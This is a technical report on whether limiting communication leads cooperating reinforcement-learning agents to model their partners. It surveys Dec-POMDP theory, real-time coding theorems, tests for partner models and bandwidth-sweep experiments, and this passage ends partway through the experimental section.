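# Do limits on communication lead cooperating learned agents to model one another?

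## Cooperating agents, limited channels and what counts as a model of a partner

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that the reward tends to rise. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and all receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Usually each agent sees only part of the situation. For example, a warehouse robot knows its own delivery order but not that of the robot coming the other way. The robots can share what they know if they have a communication channel, but real channels have limited capacity, use energy and lose messages.

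Limiting communication may lead cooperating agents to form partner models, because an agent that isn't told its partner's aims might have to work them out. A partner model is information about another agent's hidden state, ability, goal or policy that an agent uses to choose its own actions. The causal claim is that reducing communication, while holding fixed the task, the reward, the learning algorithm and what each agent can see, makes partner models appear or grow stronger. Finding partner models in agents that cannot communicate does not establish this claim, because the same agents might have formed them with a wide channel too. Good teamwork over a narrow channel is also insufficient evidence, since teams can coordinate in several ways without modeling one another.

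### Two agents and two corridors

A toy game illustrates the difficulty. Two agents, A and B, choose at the same moment between a left and a right corridor. In each round, each agent has a goal that makes one corridor shorter for it. That corridor is left or right with equal probability, and the partner cannot see which. The team earns a point for each agent that takes its shorter corridor. If both enter the same corridor, they jam, and the team loses a point instead of earning any.

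If the agents can tell each other everything, they score two points when their short corridors differ and one when they coincide and one agent has to give way, for an average of 1.5. If they can't communicate and each simply follows its own goal, they jam half the time and average 0.5. If they instead always play "A left, B right", regardless of their goals, they never jam and average 1. No silent strategy beats that, so in this version total silence favours a fixed rule. B has no evidence about A's goal from which to build a model.

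Suppose instead that the agents first walk a few steps across a hall, and that B can watch A drift towards one side. B can now infer A's goal, take the other corridor and bring the average back to 1.5 without a message. If a pillar hides A at the moment of choice, B must also have kept the clue in memory. The causal claim has a chance only in games like this second one, where some evidence about the partner survives the loss of messages. (A single bit from A, naming its corridor, would also restore the full 1.5, so a very narrow channel may leave nothing to infer.)

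Robots face the same problem in real planning tasks. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of pathfinding for many robots, includes an ambiguous corridor state with two valid joint moves. Agents that sample their moves independently and with equal probability choose a valid pair half the time.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually write such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine components.

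$\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents. $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states of the world. In the corridor game, a state includes both agents' positions and private goals. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions $\mathbb{A}_i$, and $T$ gives the probability that a joint action leads from one state to another. $R$ assigns one reward to the whole team. $\mathbb{O}_i$ contains the observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and the discount $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards.

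An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after a local history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. B's policy does not take A's history as input, so B can respond to A's goal only through what B has observed, including any messages.

An agent's current observation often leaves out information it needs. Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies using the whole history. Most learned agents therefore have a recurrent network, whose internal state at each step depends on the new observation and the previous internal state. If a clue about the partner is no longer in view, a model of the partner would have to be stored in this internal state, and most researchers look for one there.

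In principle, an agent in a Dec-POMDP needs a model of its partners. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, explain that each agent should keep a belief about both the state of the world and the other agents' policies or histories. Computing that belief exactly is intractable in general. Practitioners instead train recurrent networks and hope they learn something like it, but Tessera and colleagues doubt that they usually do.

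Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the same framework and split the reward into a part for ordinary actions and a part for communication that is never positive. They prove that if messages carry no penalty and can convey an agent's entire observation, no policy beats sending everything. The team then faces the problem of one agent that receives all the observations, and the worst-case difficulty of finding a good plan drops from NEXP-complete (roughly doubly exponential) to PSPACE-complete (roughly exponential). This is the best theoretical reason to take the causal claim seriously, because limits or penalties on communication leave agents with private information that they could otherwise share. But the theorem concerns optimal teams, and a learning algorithm may stop at a much simpler policy.

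### How training can let information in

Most cooperative agents learn by co-training, in which each agent adapts to the others while they adapt to it. Two agents that have played the corridor game a million times together have had many chances to settle who goes left. The alternative is to train one agent with a varied set of partners whose policies stay fixed, which makes such a private arrangement harder to reach.

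Designers also tend to use centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative problems. During training, the algorithm may use the full state, all the agents' actions and even their policies. Often a "critic", a network that estimates the team's future reward from this complete view, guides the updates. The critic is discarded after training, and each agent then acts on its own history. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he counts any information unavailable at execution as centralised. This matters for the causal claim because "no communication" often describes only the finished team, and information about the partner may have shaped an agent's weights throughout training.

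Where a channel exists, researchers often let the agents invent their own code, in a field known as emergent communication. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic game in which a sender observes something and sends a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary to a receiver, which acts on the symbols and its own observation. The symbols start out meaningless, and if training succeeds, reward shapes both networks until they share a code. A small vocabulary and short messages force that code to compress what the sender observed. Some methods let more information pass between the agents during training. In DIAL, described in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022), gradients (the signals used to update a network's weights) flow from one agent to the other.

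### Kinds of channel constraint

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) sorts constraints into limited bandwidth and lossy communication, and notes that much of the research is on bandwidth. A finer division is more useful here because the constraints do not all give an agent the same reason to model its partner.

- No channel, so that agents have only their observations.
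- A cap on size, such as two bits per decision or a vocabulary of four symbols.
- A cap on frequency or timing. *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (2021) limits when and how often two agents may communicate.
- A price. *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) turns limited bandwidth into a penalty that an agent incurs when it opens its gate to send.
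- Restricted links, where only agents within range or on a given network can talk. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) lists range alongside bandwidth, noise and loss.
- Noise, loss or delay, which leave the receiver with a corrupted, missing or stale message.

A system's message budget is the amount or share of communication it may use. A cap on how much can be sent mainly affects the sender, which must choose what to send, while delay mainly affects the receiver. If agent A's last message is ten steps old, agent B benefits from predicting what A has done since. In theory, then, delayed and lost messages give agents a more direct incentive to model their partners than a size cap does.

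All of these limit messages. Limiting what an agent can observe is different, and when a study changes both at once, we cannot tell which change caused the result. Pynadath and Tambe treat communication cost and observability as separate dimensions. In the corridor game, covering B's camera makes a message from A more valuable, but it also removes the evidence B could have used to infer A's goal without a message.

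Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, show how to separate the effect of what agents can observe from the effect of how much they can communicate. In one simulation, two robot arms hold a bar whose position reveals where the partner is steering. Chauhan and Bera remove the bar's pose and motion and the partner's hand from one arm's observations, but keep the bodies, physics, reward and two-bit message rate the same. In another simulation, two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles. Every channel tested there gave a success rate within 0.001 of that with no communication, because each humanoid could already get the information in a message by sensing its own joints, so a tighter message limit could hardly have affected the pair.

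*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, can confine agents to certain rooms, cap their messages and restrict who may write to whom, in any combination. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), which studies pairs of agents built on language models, more cleanly separates seeing the partner's state, receiving its knowledge of objects and predicting its next action. But it defines partner modelling broadly enough to include an agent that only reacts to what it sees its partner doing.

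### Three tests for a partner model

A stricter standard needs three tests.

1. Decoding: an observer can read the partner's hidden variable from the agent's internal state.
2. Intervention: a change to that internal state changes the agent's behaviour in the way that a real change in the partner would.
3. Unfamiliar partners: both results hold with partners that the agent never met in training.

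To decode the hidden variable, researchers train a probe, normally a simple classifier, to predict it from the network's activity. The probe must not influence the agent, which *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) specifies as no gradient and no reward passing from probe to agent.

A good probe score can still mislead. If A always goes left, a probe on B will predict A's corridor perfectly by giving the same answer every time, so in the corridor game the probe should predict A's randomly drawn goal instead. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, had this problem with agents that favoured certain destinations, and shuffled the order of the agents to remove it. They also probed the raw observations to check whether the network had made the information more explicit than it was in the input.

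Messages also complicate probing. If A sends its goal, B's memory will contain it, and a probe may find it more easily there than in any team that doesn't communicate. A naive comparison could then show information about the partner falling as the channel narrows, even while B infers more on its own. A fair test has to measure what B's memory contains about A beyond what the messages delivered, for instance by probing before a message arrives.

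Decoding also doesn't show whether the agent uses the information, but intervention can test this. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) to predict sequences that two interacting automata generated. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each automaton almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though steering worked less well for some processes they tried. The network predicts agents from outside and takes no actions, so the result is evidence about the method more than about teamwork.

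*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model for information about its own position and goal in a grid world. Copying in activity from an altered grid never changed the model's next action in 456 runs when done at a single layer, even at the sites used for probing, but always did when done at all layers. Information can be decoded from one part of a network even if that part alone does not control behaviour, and a failed intervention at one layer does not prove that the network ignores the information.

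For the corridor game, the intervention would be to take B's memory from a round in which A's goal was left, replace the relevant part with the same part from a round in which A's goal was right, and see whether B switches to the left corridor. Showing only that B's behaviour changes is not enough, since random damage changes behaviour too.

The test with unfamiliar partners separates inference from habits that suit one training partner. For example, in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) evaluated their agents with partners whose combinations of working speeds were new to them. The new partner's behaviour must still give some evidence of its goal before the fork. If it moves at random until then, no model could infer its goal, and B's failure is little evidence that B doesn't model its partner.

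### Models from reward and models by design

Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agents an ordinary recurrent network and trained them only on the task reward. Any partner model in such an agent is emergent, meaning that it formed because it helped with the task. Other researchers build the model in. *ToM2Vec* (2026) adds a training objective that pushes an agent's internal vectors to match its partner's hidden states. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives the agent a separate belief module, trained on its own targets to predict the partner's future actions. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equips agents to infer a partner's private goal in a game where the team gains by collecting coins in both agents' goal colours.

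If a built-in model of the partner raises the team's reward, information about the partner was useful. That makes it more plausible that reward alone could produce a model, but it does not show that reward did, or that a narrow channel was the cause. Only emergent models bear directly on the causal claim. Centralised training is an intermediate case, because a critic that sees the partner's state guides the updates, but no term in the objective requires the agent to represent that state. This report counts the resulting models as emergent, although their training relied on information that is unavailable at execution.

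### What else a narrow channel might produce

Four other outcomes compete with partner models, and each can raise the team's reward.

- Convention: the agents settle in training on a fixed pattern such as "A left, B right", the kind of shortcut that Tessera and colleagues hold responsible for much apparent success in the field.
- Compression: A learns to pack what B needs into fewer or shorter messages, down to the one bit that names its corridor.
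- Signalling by action: A conveys its goal through ordinary movement, perhaps by veering left earlier than it needs to, a possibility that Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge even for teams they label as having no communication.
- Specialisation: the agents divide the work so that they seldom depend on each other's private information, as when A takes over every delivery on the left side of the building.

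## Theory: what the best sender must track when messages are scarce

Exact results are hard to get for the corridor game because both agents move and both have private goals. Theorists have made more progress with a simpler team. One agent, the sender, watches a changing quantity and transmits symbols. The other, the receiver, can't see the quantity and must estimate its current value from the symbols. Theorists have proved that the sender can forget almost everything it has seen and still be optimal, provided it keeps track of what the receiver has in memory.

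This record is a partner model that the agent with the private information keeps of the agent that lacks it. The modeling went the other way in the corridor game, where B had to work out A's private goal.

### A sender, a channel and a receiver

Mahajan and Teneketzis, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Communication*, set up the problem as follows. A source produces values $X_1, X_2, \dots$ from a finite set. It is a Markov source, meaning that the probabilities of the next value depend only on the current one. At step $t$ the sender sees $X_t$ and picks a symbol $Z_t$, using anything it has seen so far. A noisy channel then delivers a symbol $Y_t$, which may differ from $Z_t$. The receiver has a memory of fixed size, with content $M_t$ after step $t$. It estimates the source value and updates its memory by two rules:

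$$\hat X_t = g_t(Y_t, M_{t-1}), \qquad M_t = l_t(Y_t, M_{t-1}).$$

A distortion function $\rho_t(X_t, \hat X_t)$ gives the penalty for a poor estimate, and the team minimises the expected sum of penalties over $T$ steps. Noise and the number of different symbols the sender can use limit the channel.

The receiver must produce each estimate immediately. Standard information theory is poorly suited to this problem because it relies on coding long sequences, which takes time. Mahajan and Teneketzis instead treat the sender and receiver as a team making decisions in sequence.

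The sender's rule could in principle depend on its whole history, which grows at every step. Witsenhausen's *On the Structure of Real-Time Source Coders* (1979) showed that the sender can discard some of that history when the channel has no noise. *On Optimal Zero-Delay Coding of Vector Markov Sources* (2013) states his theorem for a source like the one above: the team loses nothing if the sender chooses each symbol using only the current source value and the symbols it has already sent. Because the channel has no noise, those symbols are also exactly what the receiver has received.

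Walrand and Varaiya later compressed the record of sent symbols. In their theorem, which the same 2013 paper restates, the sender needs only $X_t$ and

$$\pi_t(x) = P(X_t = x \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{t-1}).$$

$\pi_t$ lists the probabilities a receiver who remembers all earlier symbols would assign to the source values before the next symbol arrives. So the sender compares the true value with the receiver's belief about it. The list of sent symbols grows without limit, but $\pi_t$ always has one entry per source value, and the sender can update it from the previous $\pi$, the last coding rule and the last symbol.

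With a noisy channel the sender no longer knows which symbols arrived. Teneketzis (2006), in *On the Structure of Optimal Real-Time Encoders and Decoders in Noisy Communication*, worked out the form of optimal senders and receivers for this case. Mahajan and Teneketzis give the sender's half as

$$Z_t = c_t(X_t, P_{M_{t-1}}), \qquad t = 2, \dots, T.$$

Here $P_{M_{t-1}}(m)$ is the probability, given everything the sender has seen and sent, that the receiver's memory holds $m$. The theorem holds for any fixed receiver, however badly designed, so it also holds for the receiver in the best possible pair.

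### Why the belief is enough

The proof treats the receiver as part of the sender's environment. The receiver's two rules, $g$ and $l$, are held fixed, and the question is what the sender needs to know to predict the consequences of each symbol it might send.

The next source value depends only on the current one, not on what the sender transmits. The sender can compute its next belief about the receiver's memory, $P_{M_t}$, from its current belief, $P_{M_{t-1}}$, and the symbol it chooses, $Z_t$. It first uses the channel's error probabilities to find the joint probabilities of what the receiver has just heard and what it already had in memory. It then applies the receiver's memory rule to get $P_{M_t}$. The expected penalty at step $t$ depends on the source value and these joint probabilities.

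The pair $(X_t, P_{M_{t-1}})$ therefore behaves like the state of an ordinary decision problem with one agent, which observes the state completely and whose action is $Z_t$. Such a problem always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state. Mahajan and Teneketzis (2007), in *On Real-Time Communication Systems with Noisy Feedback*, write out the central step. With $B_t$ for the sender's belief about the receiver's memory just before it sends,

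$$\Pr(X_{t+1}, B_{t+1} \mid X^t, B^t, Z^t) = \Pr(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)\,\Pr(B_{t+1} \mid B_t, Z_t, l_t),$$

where $X^t$ means the whole sequence up to $t$. On the right-hand side the history has disappeared.

The update uses $l_t$, the receiver's memory rule, so the sender must know the receiver's policy to track the receiver's state. The receiver must also know the sender's policy, because its best estimate minimises the expected penalty under the probabilities $\Pr(X_t = x \mid Y_t, M_{t-1})$, which depend on how the sender turns source values into symbols. The designer supplies both policies in these papers, but co-training would have to build that knowledge into the weights of trained agents.

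### What feedback changes

If the channel has no noise, or if the receiver reports back perfectly what it heard, the sender knows exactly what the receiver's memory contains. Its model of the receiver is then a copy of that memory, with all the probability on one possible content. If the channel is noisy and there is no feedback, the sender has to estimate what the memory contains. Mahajan and Teneketzis's 2007 paper covers the case in between, in which the receiver reports back over a channel that is also noisy. Neither agent ever knows exactly what the other knows, so each has a belief about what the other has observed. The sender revises its belief three times within each step, after choosing its symbol, after the noisy report comes back and after the receiver updates its memory.

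A sender with a small set of symbols and a clean channel therefore needs, at most, to keep a record of what it has told the receiver. But it must infer what the receiver knows when messages may be lost or corrupted and it gets no acknowledgement.

When the channel has no effective constraint, neither is necessary, because the sender can transmit $X_t$ and the receiver can copy it. A model of the receiver therefore helps an optimal sender only when the channel is constrained, as the causal claim predicts.

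Much less theory exists for two senders than for one. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2009), in *On the Structure of Real-Time Encoders and Decoders in a Multi-Terminal Communication*, study two senders that each see part of a source and report to one receiver. Each must account for what the other is doing, because their observations are correlated and the penalty depends on both parts together. Nayyar and Teneketzis found a compact summary that each sender can work from when the two streams of observations are independent given some fixed hidden variable. They write that a method for any form of correlation "has so far remained elusive".

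### Silence as a message

When each message carries a penalty, the sender must also decide whether to send at all. In remote estimation, the sender either transmits the exact state or stays quiet. Talli, Santi and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Communication for Remote Control of Finite-State Markov Processes*, model this as a two-agent Dec-POMDP with a penalty $\beta$ per message. To send the fewest messages while keeping the receiver always right, the sender should transmit if and only if the current state differs from the one the receiver considers most likely before hearing anything.

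Suppose the receiver knew the state at the previous step, so it can work out the probability of each state now. Silence identifies a state as surely as a message would if the sender stays quiet only in that state, but if the sender stays quiet in two possible states, the receiver can't tell them apart. So at each step the sender can communicate one state without a message, and it sends the fewest messages by choosing the most likely one. It can follow this rule only if it knows the receiver's best guess.

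Silence is informative here because the sender decides when to communicate and the receiver knows its rule. Talli and colleagues compare this "push" arrangement with a "pull" arrangement, in which the receiver requests updates. When the receiver hasn't asked for an update, hearing nothing tells it nothing. They prove that the best push policy does at least as well as the best pull policy, which in turn does at least as well as the best fixed schedule. In a simulated control task with ten states, the push policies they computed beat the best pull policy by a clear margin. (Learned gates, which open only when a message seems worth its price, make the same choice as the push sender.)

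Lost messages weaken this effect. *Structure of optimal strategies for remote estimation over Gilbert-Elliott channel with feedback* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2017) studies a channel that switches between working and failing. The receiver can see which is happening and reports it to the sender one step later. If the channel is working and nothing arrives, the receiver rules out every state in which the sender would have transmitted. If the channel has failed, the receiver leaves its belief unchanged.

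They also show how small the sender's model can be. In one case, the source is numerical, and each value is a constant $a$ times the last one plus symmetric noise that is most likely to be near zero. The best sender transmits when $|X_t - a\hat X_{t-1}|$ reaches a threshold that depends on whether the channel was working at the previous step. The sender needs only one number from the receiver's belief, $a\hat X_{t-1}$, which is the estimate the receiver will make if it receives nothing.

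### A two-state example

In one example, a machine is either running or stopped, and at each step it switches state with probability 0.1. The sender sees the machine, and the receiver reports the last state it heard from the sender.

A sender that transmits at every step uses one message per step. If it transmits only when the machine switches, it uses 0.1 messages per step on average, and over a perfect channel the receiver is still always right. To do this, the sender has to remember what the receiver currently believes.

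On a perfect channel, though, the receiver's belief is always the machine's previous state. A sender that only compared the machine's current and previous states would behave the same as one that tracked the receiver's belief, without representing the receiver at all. A probe that seems to decode the receiver's belief from such a sender may be decoding only the sender's memory of its own last observation.

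Now let the channel drop 20% of messages, with no acknowledgement. Suppose the receiver is right, the machine switches, and the sender reports it. One step later the machine hasn't moved again. The sender now gives a probability of 0.2 to the receiver being wrong, and a repeat gets through with probability 0.8. The repeat therefore corrects an error with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If a message costs $\lambda$ and one step with a wrong estimate costs $D$, the repeat pays for itself over one step when

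$$\lambda < 0.16\,D.$$

In other words, a message has to cost less than 16% of what a single wrong step costs. The sender's belief, and with it the value of sending, depends on what has happened since the receiver was last certainly right:

| Events since then | Chance that the receiver is wrong | Chance that one message corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has just switched | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| It switched, the sender reported it once, no move since | 0.20 | 0.16 |
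| It switched, the sender reported it twice, no move since | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| It switched, the sender reported it once, it has just switched back | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In the last row, a receiver that missed the first message is right, because the machine has returned to the state the receiver still believes it is in. Suppose the penalty for sending a message is $0.7\,D$. Over one step, reporting the first switch is worthwhile ($0.8 > 0.7$), but reporting the switch back is not ($0.64 < 0.7$). A sender that only compared the machine's current state with its previous one would treat the two switches alike and get one wrong. To get both right, the sender needs some record of what the receiver may have missed.

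The one-step calculation understates the value of a repeat because errors last. If the sender reports each switch only once, a correct receiver becomes wrong with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ per step and stays wrong until the machine next switches, which takes ten steps on average. In the long run it is wrong one step in six. Correcting an error now saves about 8.3 wrong steps on average, rather than ten, because the corrected receiver may miss the next switch. If the sender then goes back to reporting each switch once, a single repeat is worth sending at any price up to about $1.33\,D$.

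If the sender received acknowledgements, it would repeat a message only when it knew the message had been lost. Without them, four out of five first repeats go to a receiver that is already right. Talli and colleagues say their results extend to a channel that loses messages at a fixed rate only if acknowledgements tell the sender what arrived.

### A limit on what any agent can infer

So far, scarce messages have given the sender more reason to model its partner. For an agent trying to learn a partner's secret, there is also a limit that works against the causal claim. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let $G$ be A's goal, and let $M$ be B's internal state. B computes $M$ from its observations $O$ and the messages $Z$ it receives, using weights fixed before the round began.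 If A's goal is drawn afresh each round, then

$$I(G; M) \le I(G; O, Z) = I(G; O) + I(G; Z \mid O),$$

where $I$ measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The equality is the chain rule, which Gorantla and Coleman (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Viewpoints on Optimal Causal Coding-Decoding Problems*, use to divide what a receiver learns from a stream of symbols into the gain from each one. A one-bit message can add at most one bit.

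Prior knowledge reduces how much B has to learn. If A's goal is left nine times in ten, B starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit if left and right were equally likely. But B can't learn anything more about the goal in a particular round from a prior about goals in general.

Suppose A has three equally likely goals: left, middle and right. B's uncertainty is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits, so a one-bit message leaves at least 0.585 bits. The lowest A can achieve is 0.667 bits, because one bit can't divide three equal options evenly. A's best option is to separate one goal from the other two, for example by sending "middle" or "not middle", after which B guesses correctly two times in three.

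Suppose B also glimpses A's movement. A leans towards its goal if the goal is left or right, and leans either way at random if the goal is middle. The glimpse alone gives B 0.667 bits about the goal, and B again guesses right two times in three. Together, the message and the glimpse give B all 1.585 bits, so it always guesses right. If the designer closes the channel, B has only the 0.667 bits from the glimpse, so it needs to infer more about A from less information.

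Training could still produce the effect that the causal claim predicts. If A can send a message with three possible values, B never needs the glimpse, and reward gives it no reason to learn what a lean means. Without messages, reading the lean raises B's success from one in three to two in three. Closing the channel can therefore create inference from observation even as the total information in B's memory falls. If B has no glimpse either, closing the channel leaves it with the prior alone. (A might also learn to lean more clearly, which would be signalling by action.)

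A can also convey information by staying silent. If A may send 0, send 1 or say nothing, it has three signals, which are enough to identify all three goals if B knows the code and the channel loses no messages. B can therefore learn more than one bit even when each message is limited to one bit.

### When a message is worth its cost to a team

Besides contrasting free and costly messages, Pynadath and Tambe classify team problems by what the agents can observe. For each class, they ask how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given reward within a fixed number of steps.

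| What the agents observe | No messages, or costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone can identify the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Only their pooled observations identify it | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even pooled observations may leave doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, while NP-complete problems probably take longer. Free messages change the difficulty only in the two middle rows, where agents have private information that would help their partners. The lower of these two rows is the general case, which without messages is the Dec-POMDP. If sending messages reduces the agents' shared reward, a channel doesn't make the worst case easier, and no practical algorithm can guarantee the best policy for every such problem.

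Pynadath and Tambe also ask when one particular message pays. Suppose an agent notices that the team has reached its goal, while its teammates may not have noticed and may go on working for nothing. STEAM, a teamwork algorithm that Tambe published in 1997, has the agent announce the goal if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting confusion and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. This has the same form as the repeat calculation for the two-state machine. The agent's model of its teammates is a single probability, which the designer provides.

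Pynadath and Tambe derive the exact condition for this one decision. The agent must sum over every history that could have led to the present, including what its teammates might now believe, and over every future with and without the message. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps, but searching for the best overall policy would take far longer. When they compared the two approaches, they found STEAM tends to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of problems. An earlier report had treated its excessive communication in one application as an anomaly.

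### What the theorems leave open

The structural theorems show that a sender can act optimally using only the current source value and a belief about the receiver, but not that it must represent that belief explicitly. Talli and colleagues prove that the current state, the last state sent and the time since then are also sufficient in their problem. A sender could store those three and learn a direct rule for when to transmit, without computing what the receiver believes. A probe might still recover the belief, because the stored items determine it.

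Recent history can also replace the belief. *Sliding Window Codes* (2023) shows that, for a noisy channel with feedback and any tolerance $\epsilon$, a policy that uses a long enough window has distortion within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. An explicit belief is unavoidable only in special cases. Gorantla and Coleman, for instance, score the receiver on how much each symbol raises the probability it assigns to the truth, so its best output is the belief itself.

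Some good policies need no partner model. In the two-state example, the agents could agree that silence always means "stopped". The sender would transmit whenever the machine was running, without remembering anything, and on a perfect channel the receiver would never be wrong. This convention uses 0.5 messages per step instead of 0.1, because the machine runs half the time. In this example, then, the sender can send 0.4 fewer messages per step by tracking the receiver's belief (or, on a perfect channel, its own last observation).

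Learning may well stop at the convention. Talli and colleagues prove that, if the penalty for sending a message is smaller than the reward for a correct estimate, remote estimation has at least one stable solution of this kind for each state, with silence standing for that state. In each solution, neither agent can do better by changing its own policy alone, so both would have to change together to reach the policy that needs fewer messages.

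They give another example with five states. The receiver controls a process that earns a reward each time it returns to its starting state. A safe route takes four steps. A gamble reaches a two-step route half the time, but the receiver can exploit this only if it knows which state the process has reached. The researchers improve one agent's policy at a time, holding the other fixed. If the sender starts by always transmitting, the pair reaches the best joint policy, in which the sender transmits only when the gamble fails. If the sender starts silent, the receiver takes the safe route. Its actions then no longer depend on what state the process is in, so the sender has no reason to transmit and the pair keeps these policies.

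How often this matters depends on the task. In a control problem with ten states, optimising the agents in turn came close to the best solution from one starting point. In an estimation problem of the same size, it did badly from both starting points. Optimising the two agents jointly did much better there, but the running time grew exponentially with the number of states. These results don't transfer directly to agents trained by gradient descent, which usually change together rather than in turn, but they do show that agents can fail to find a better policy based on the receiver's belief even when one exists.

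Reinforcement learning can find good senders when the designer supplies the receiver's belief. *Reinforcement Learning for Near-Optimal Design of Zero-Delay Codes for Markov Sources* (2023) uses that belief, Walrand and Varaiya's $\pi_t$, as the state of the decision problem, so the learner has to learn only what to send. A recurrent network given only raw observations and a reward would also have to learn to compute the belief, or something that serves the same purpose.

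## Experiments that vary the channel and measure reward and messages

Limits on communication give agents a theoretical reason to keep track of their partners, but agents can also simply send less. Researchers have tested how well teams perform with less communication by training them with wide and narrow channels and comparing the rewards. Most of these researchers wanted to save bandwidth. They measured the team's reward and sometimes its messages, but they seldom examined the internal workings of the agents that received the messages.

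### Zero to seven numbers per message

In an early sweep, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019, *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*) trained defenders in a pursuit game to guard a circle of radius 1 against intruders. Everyone moves at the same speed, and a defender that gets within 0.1 of an intruder captures it, which removes both from the game. A defender knows its own position and those of the intruders it can see, but not its teammates'. It broadcasts messages of zero to seven 8-bit numbers.

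Paulos and colleagues trained the defenders' networks to copy the choices of a centralised expert, which sees the whole game and matches defenders to intruders, instead of having them learn by trial and error. They trained separate networks for different message widths and for two fields of view. Every defender sees every intruder with a 360° view, but with a 180° view facing outwards, some intruders are visible to only one defender or to none.

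Without messages, both kinds of team did poorly compared with the expert. The 360° team came close to the expert with one number per message, and the 180° team needed two. Adding more barely helped the 360° team. Paulos and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them and don't report how many networks they trained at each message size, so small differences between scores mean little.

It makes sense that one number is enough for the 360° team. Eight bits can distinguish 256 points on the circle, spaced about 0.025 apart, a quarter of the capture distance. A defender that sees all the intruders and hears where its teammates are has all the information the expert has. It may still need to anticipate its teammates, because one new intruder can change the assignments of distant defenders. But the messages supply the information it needs to do so, and closing the channel removes that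 information, which is the opposite of what the causal claim predicts.

Paulos and colleagues also examined what the messages contained by moving one intruder around the field and watching a defender's broadcast. In the 360° team, the broadcast didn't change and depended only on the defender's own position, encoded as an angle. In the 180° team, it depended on the defender's position and on the intruders the defender could see.

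The 360° defenders left out exactly what their teammates could already see. A fixed habit explains this omission just as well as a model of the teammate, which would lead an optimal sender to leave out the same things. In every training example, every teammate could see every intruder, so "never mention intruders" was always the right rule. The part of the network that produces the message also has no memory and uses only the defender's current observation, so it can't keep a record of what a particular teammate has seen or heard.

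The 180° team would be a better place to look, since its defenders often see different intruders. Paulos and colleagues don't report whether its messages favour the intruders that teammates can't see. Even if the messages did, a defender could produce that pattern simply by reporting close intruders, without knowing what its teammates see. An intruder at distance 2 from the centre is visible from a third of the circle, while one about to land is visible from almost nowhere except near its landing point.

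A stricter test would mix the two conditions, giving the teammates the full view in some games and the half view in others. The sender would be told which only at the start of each game. A sender with a fixed habit would send the same messages in both conditions. If it instead kept track of what its teammates knew, it would leave the intruders out of its messages only when its teammates could see them, and it would need memory to retain what it was told at the start.

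### Budgets on how often agents may speak

Later work trained agents with reinforcement learning instead of having them copy an expert, and focused on how often they send messages rather than how large the messages are. It often uses a gate, a small network that controls whether an agent sends its message at each step.

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, used a training scheme called Enforcers, which pushes the gate towards a chosen message budget through a soft threshold. One of their tasks was Traffic Junction, where cars that cannot see one another have to cross an intersection without colliding. The table gives the share of steps on which the cars sent a message and the share of successful runs.

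| Budget | Easy junction: sent | Easy junction: success | Medium junction: sent | Medium junction: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 68.2% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 95.9% | – | – |

The cars on the easy junction gave up more than 70% of their messages and lost one percentage point of success. (On two rows they sent more than the budget allowed, because the threshold is soft.)

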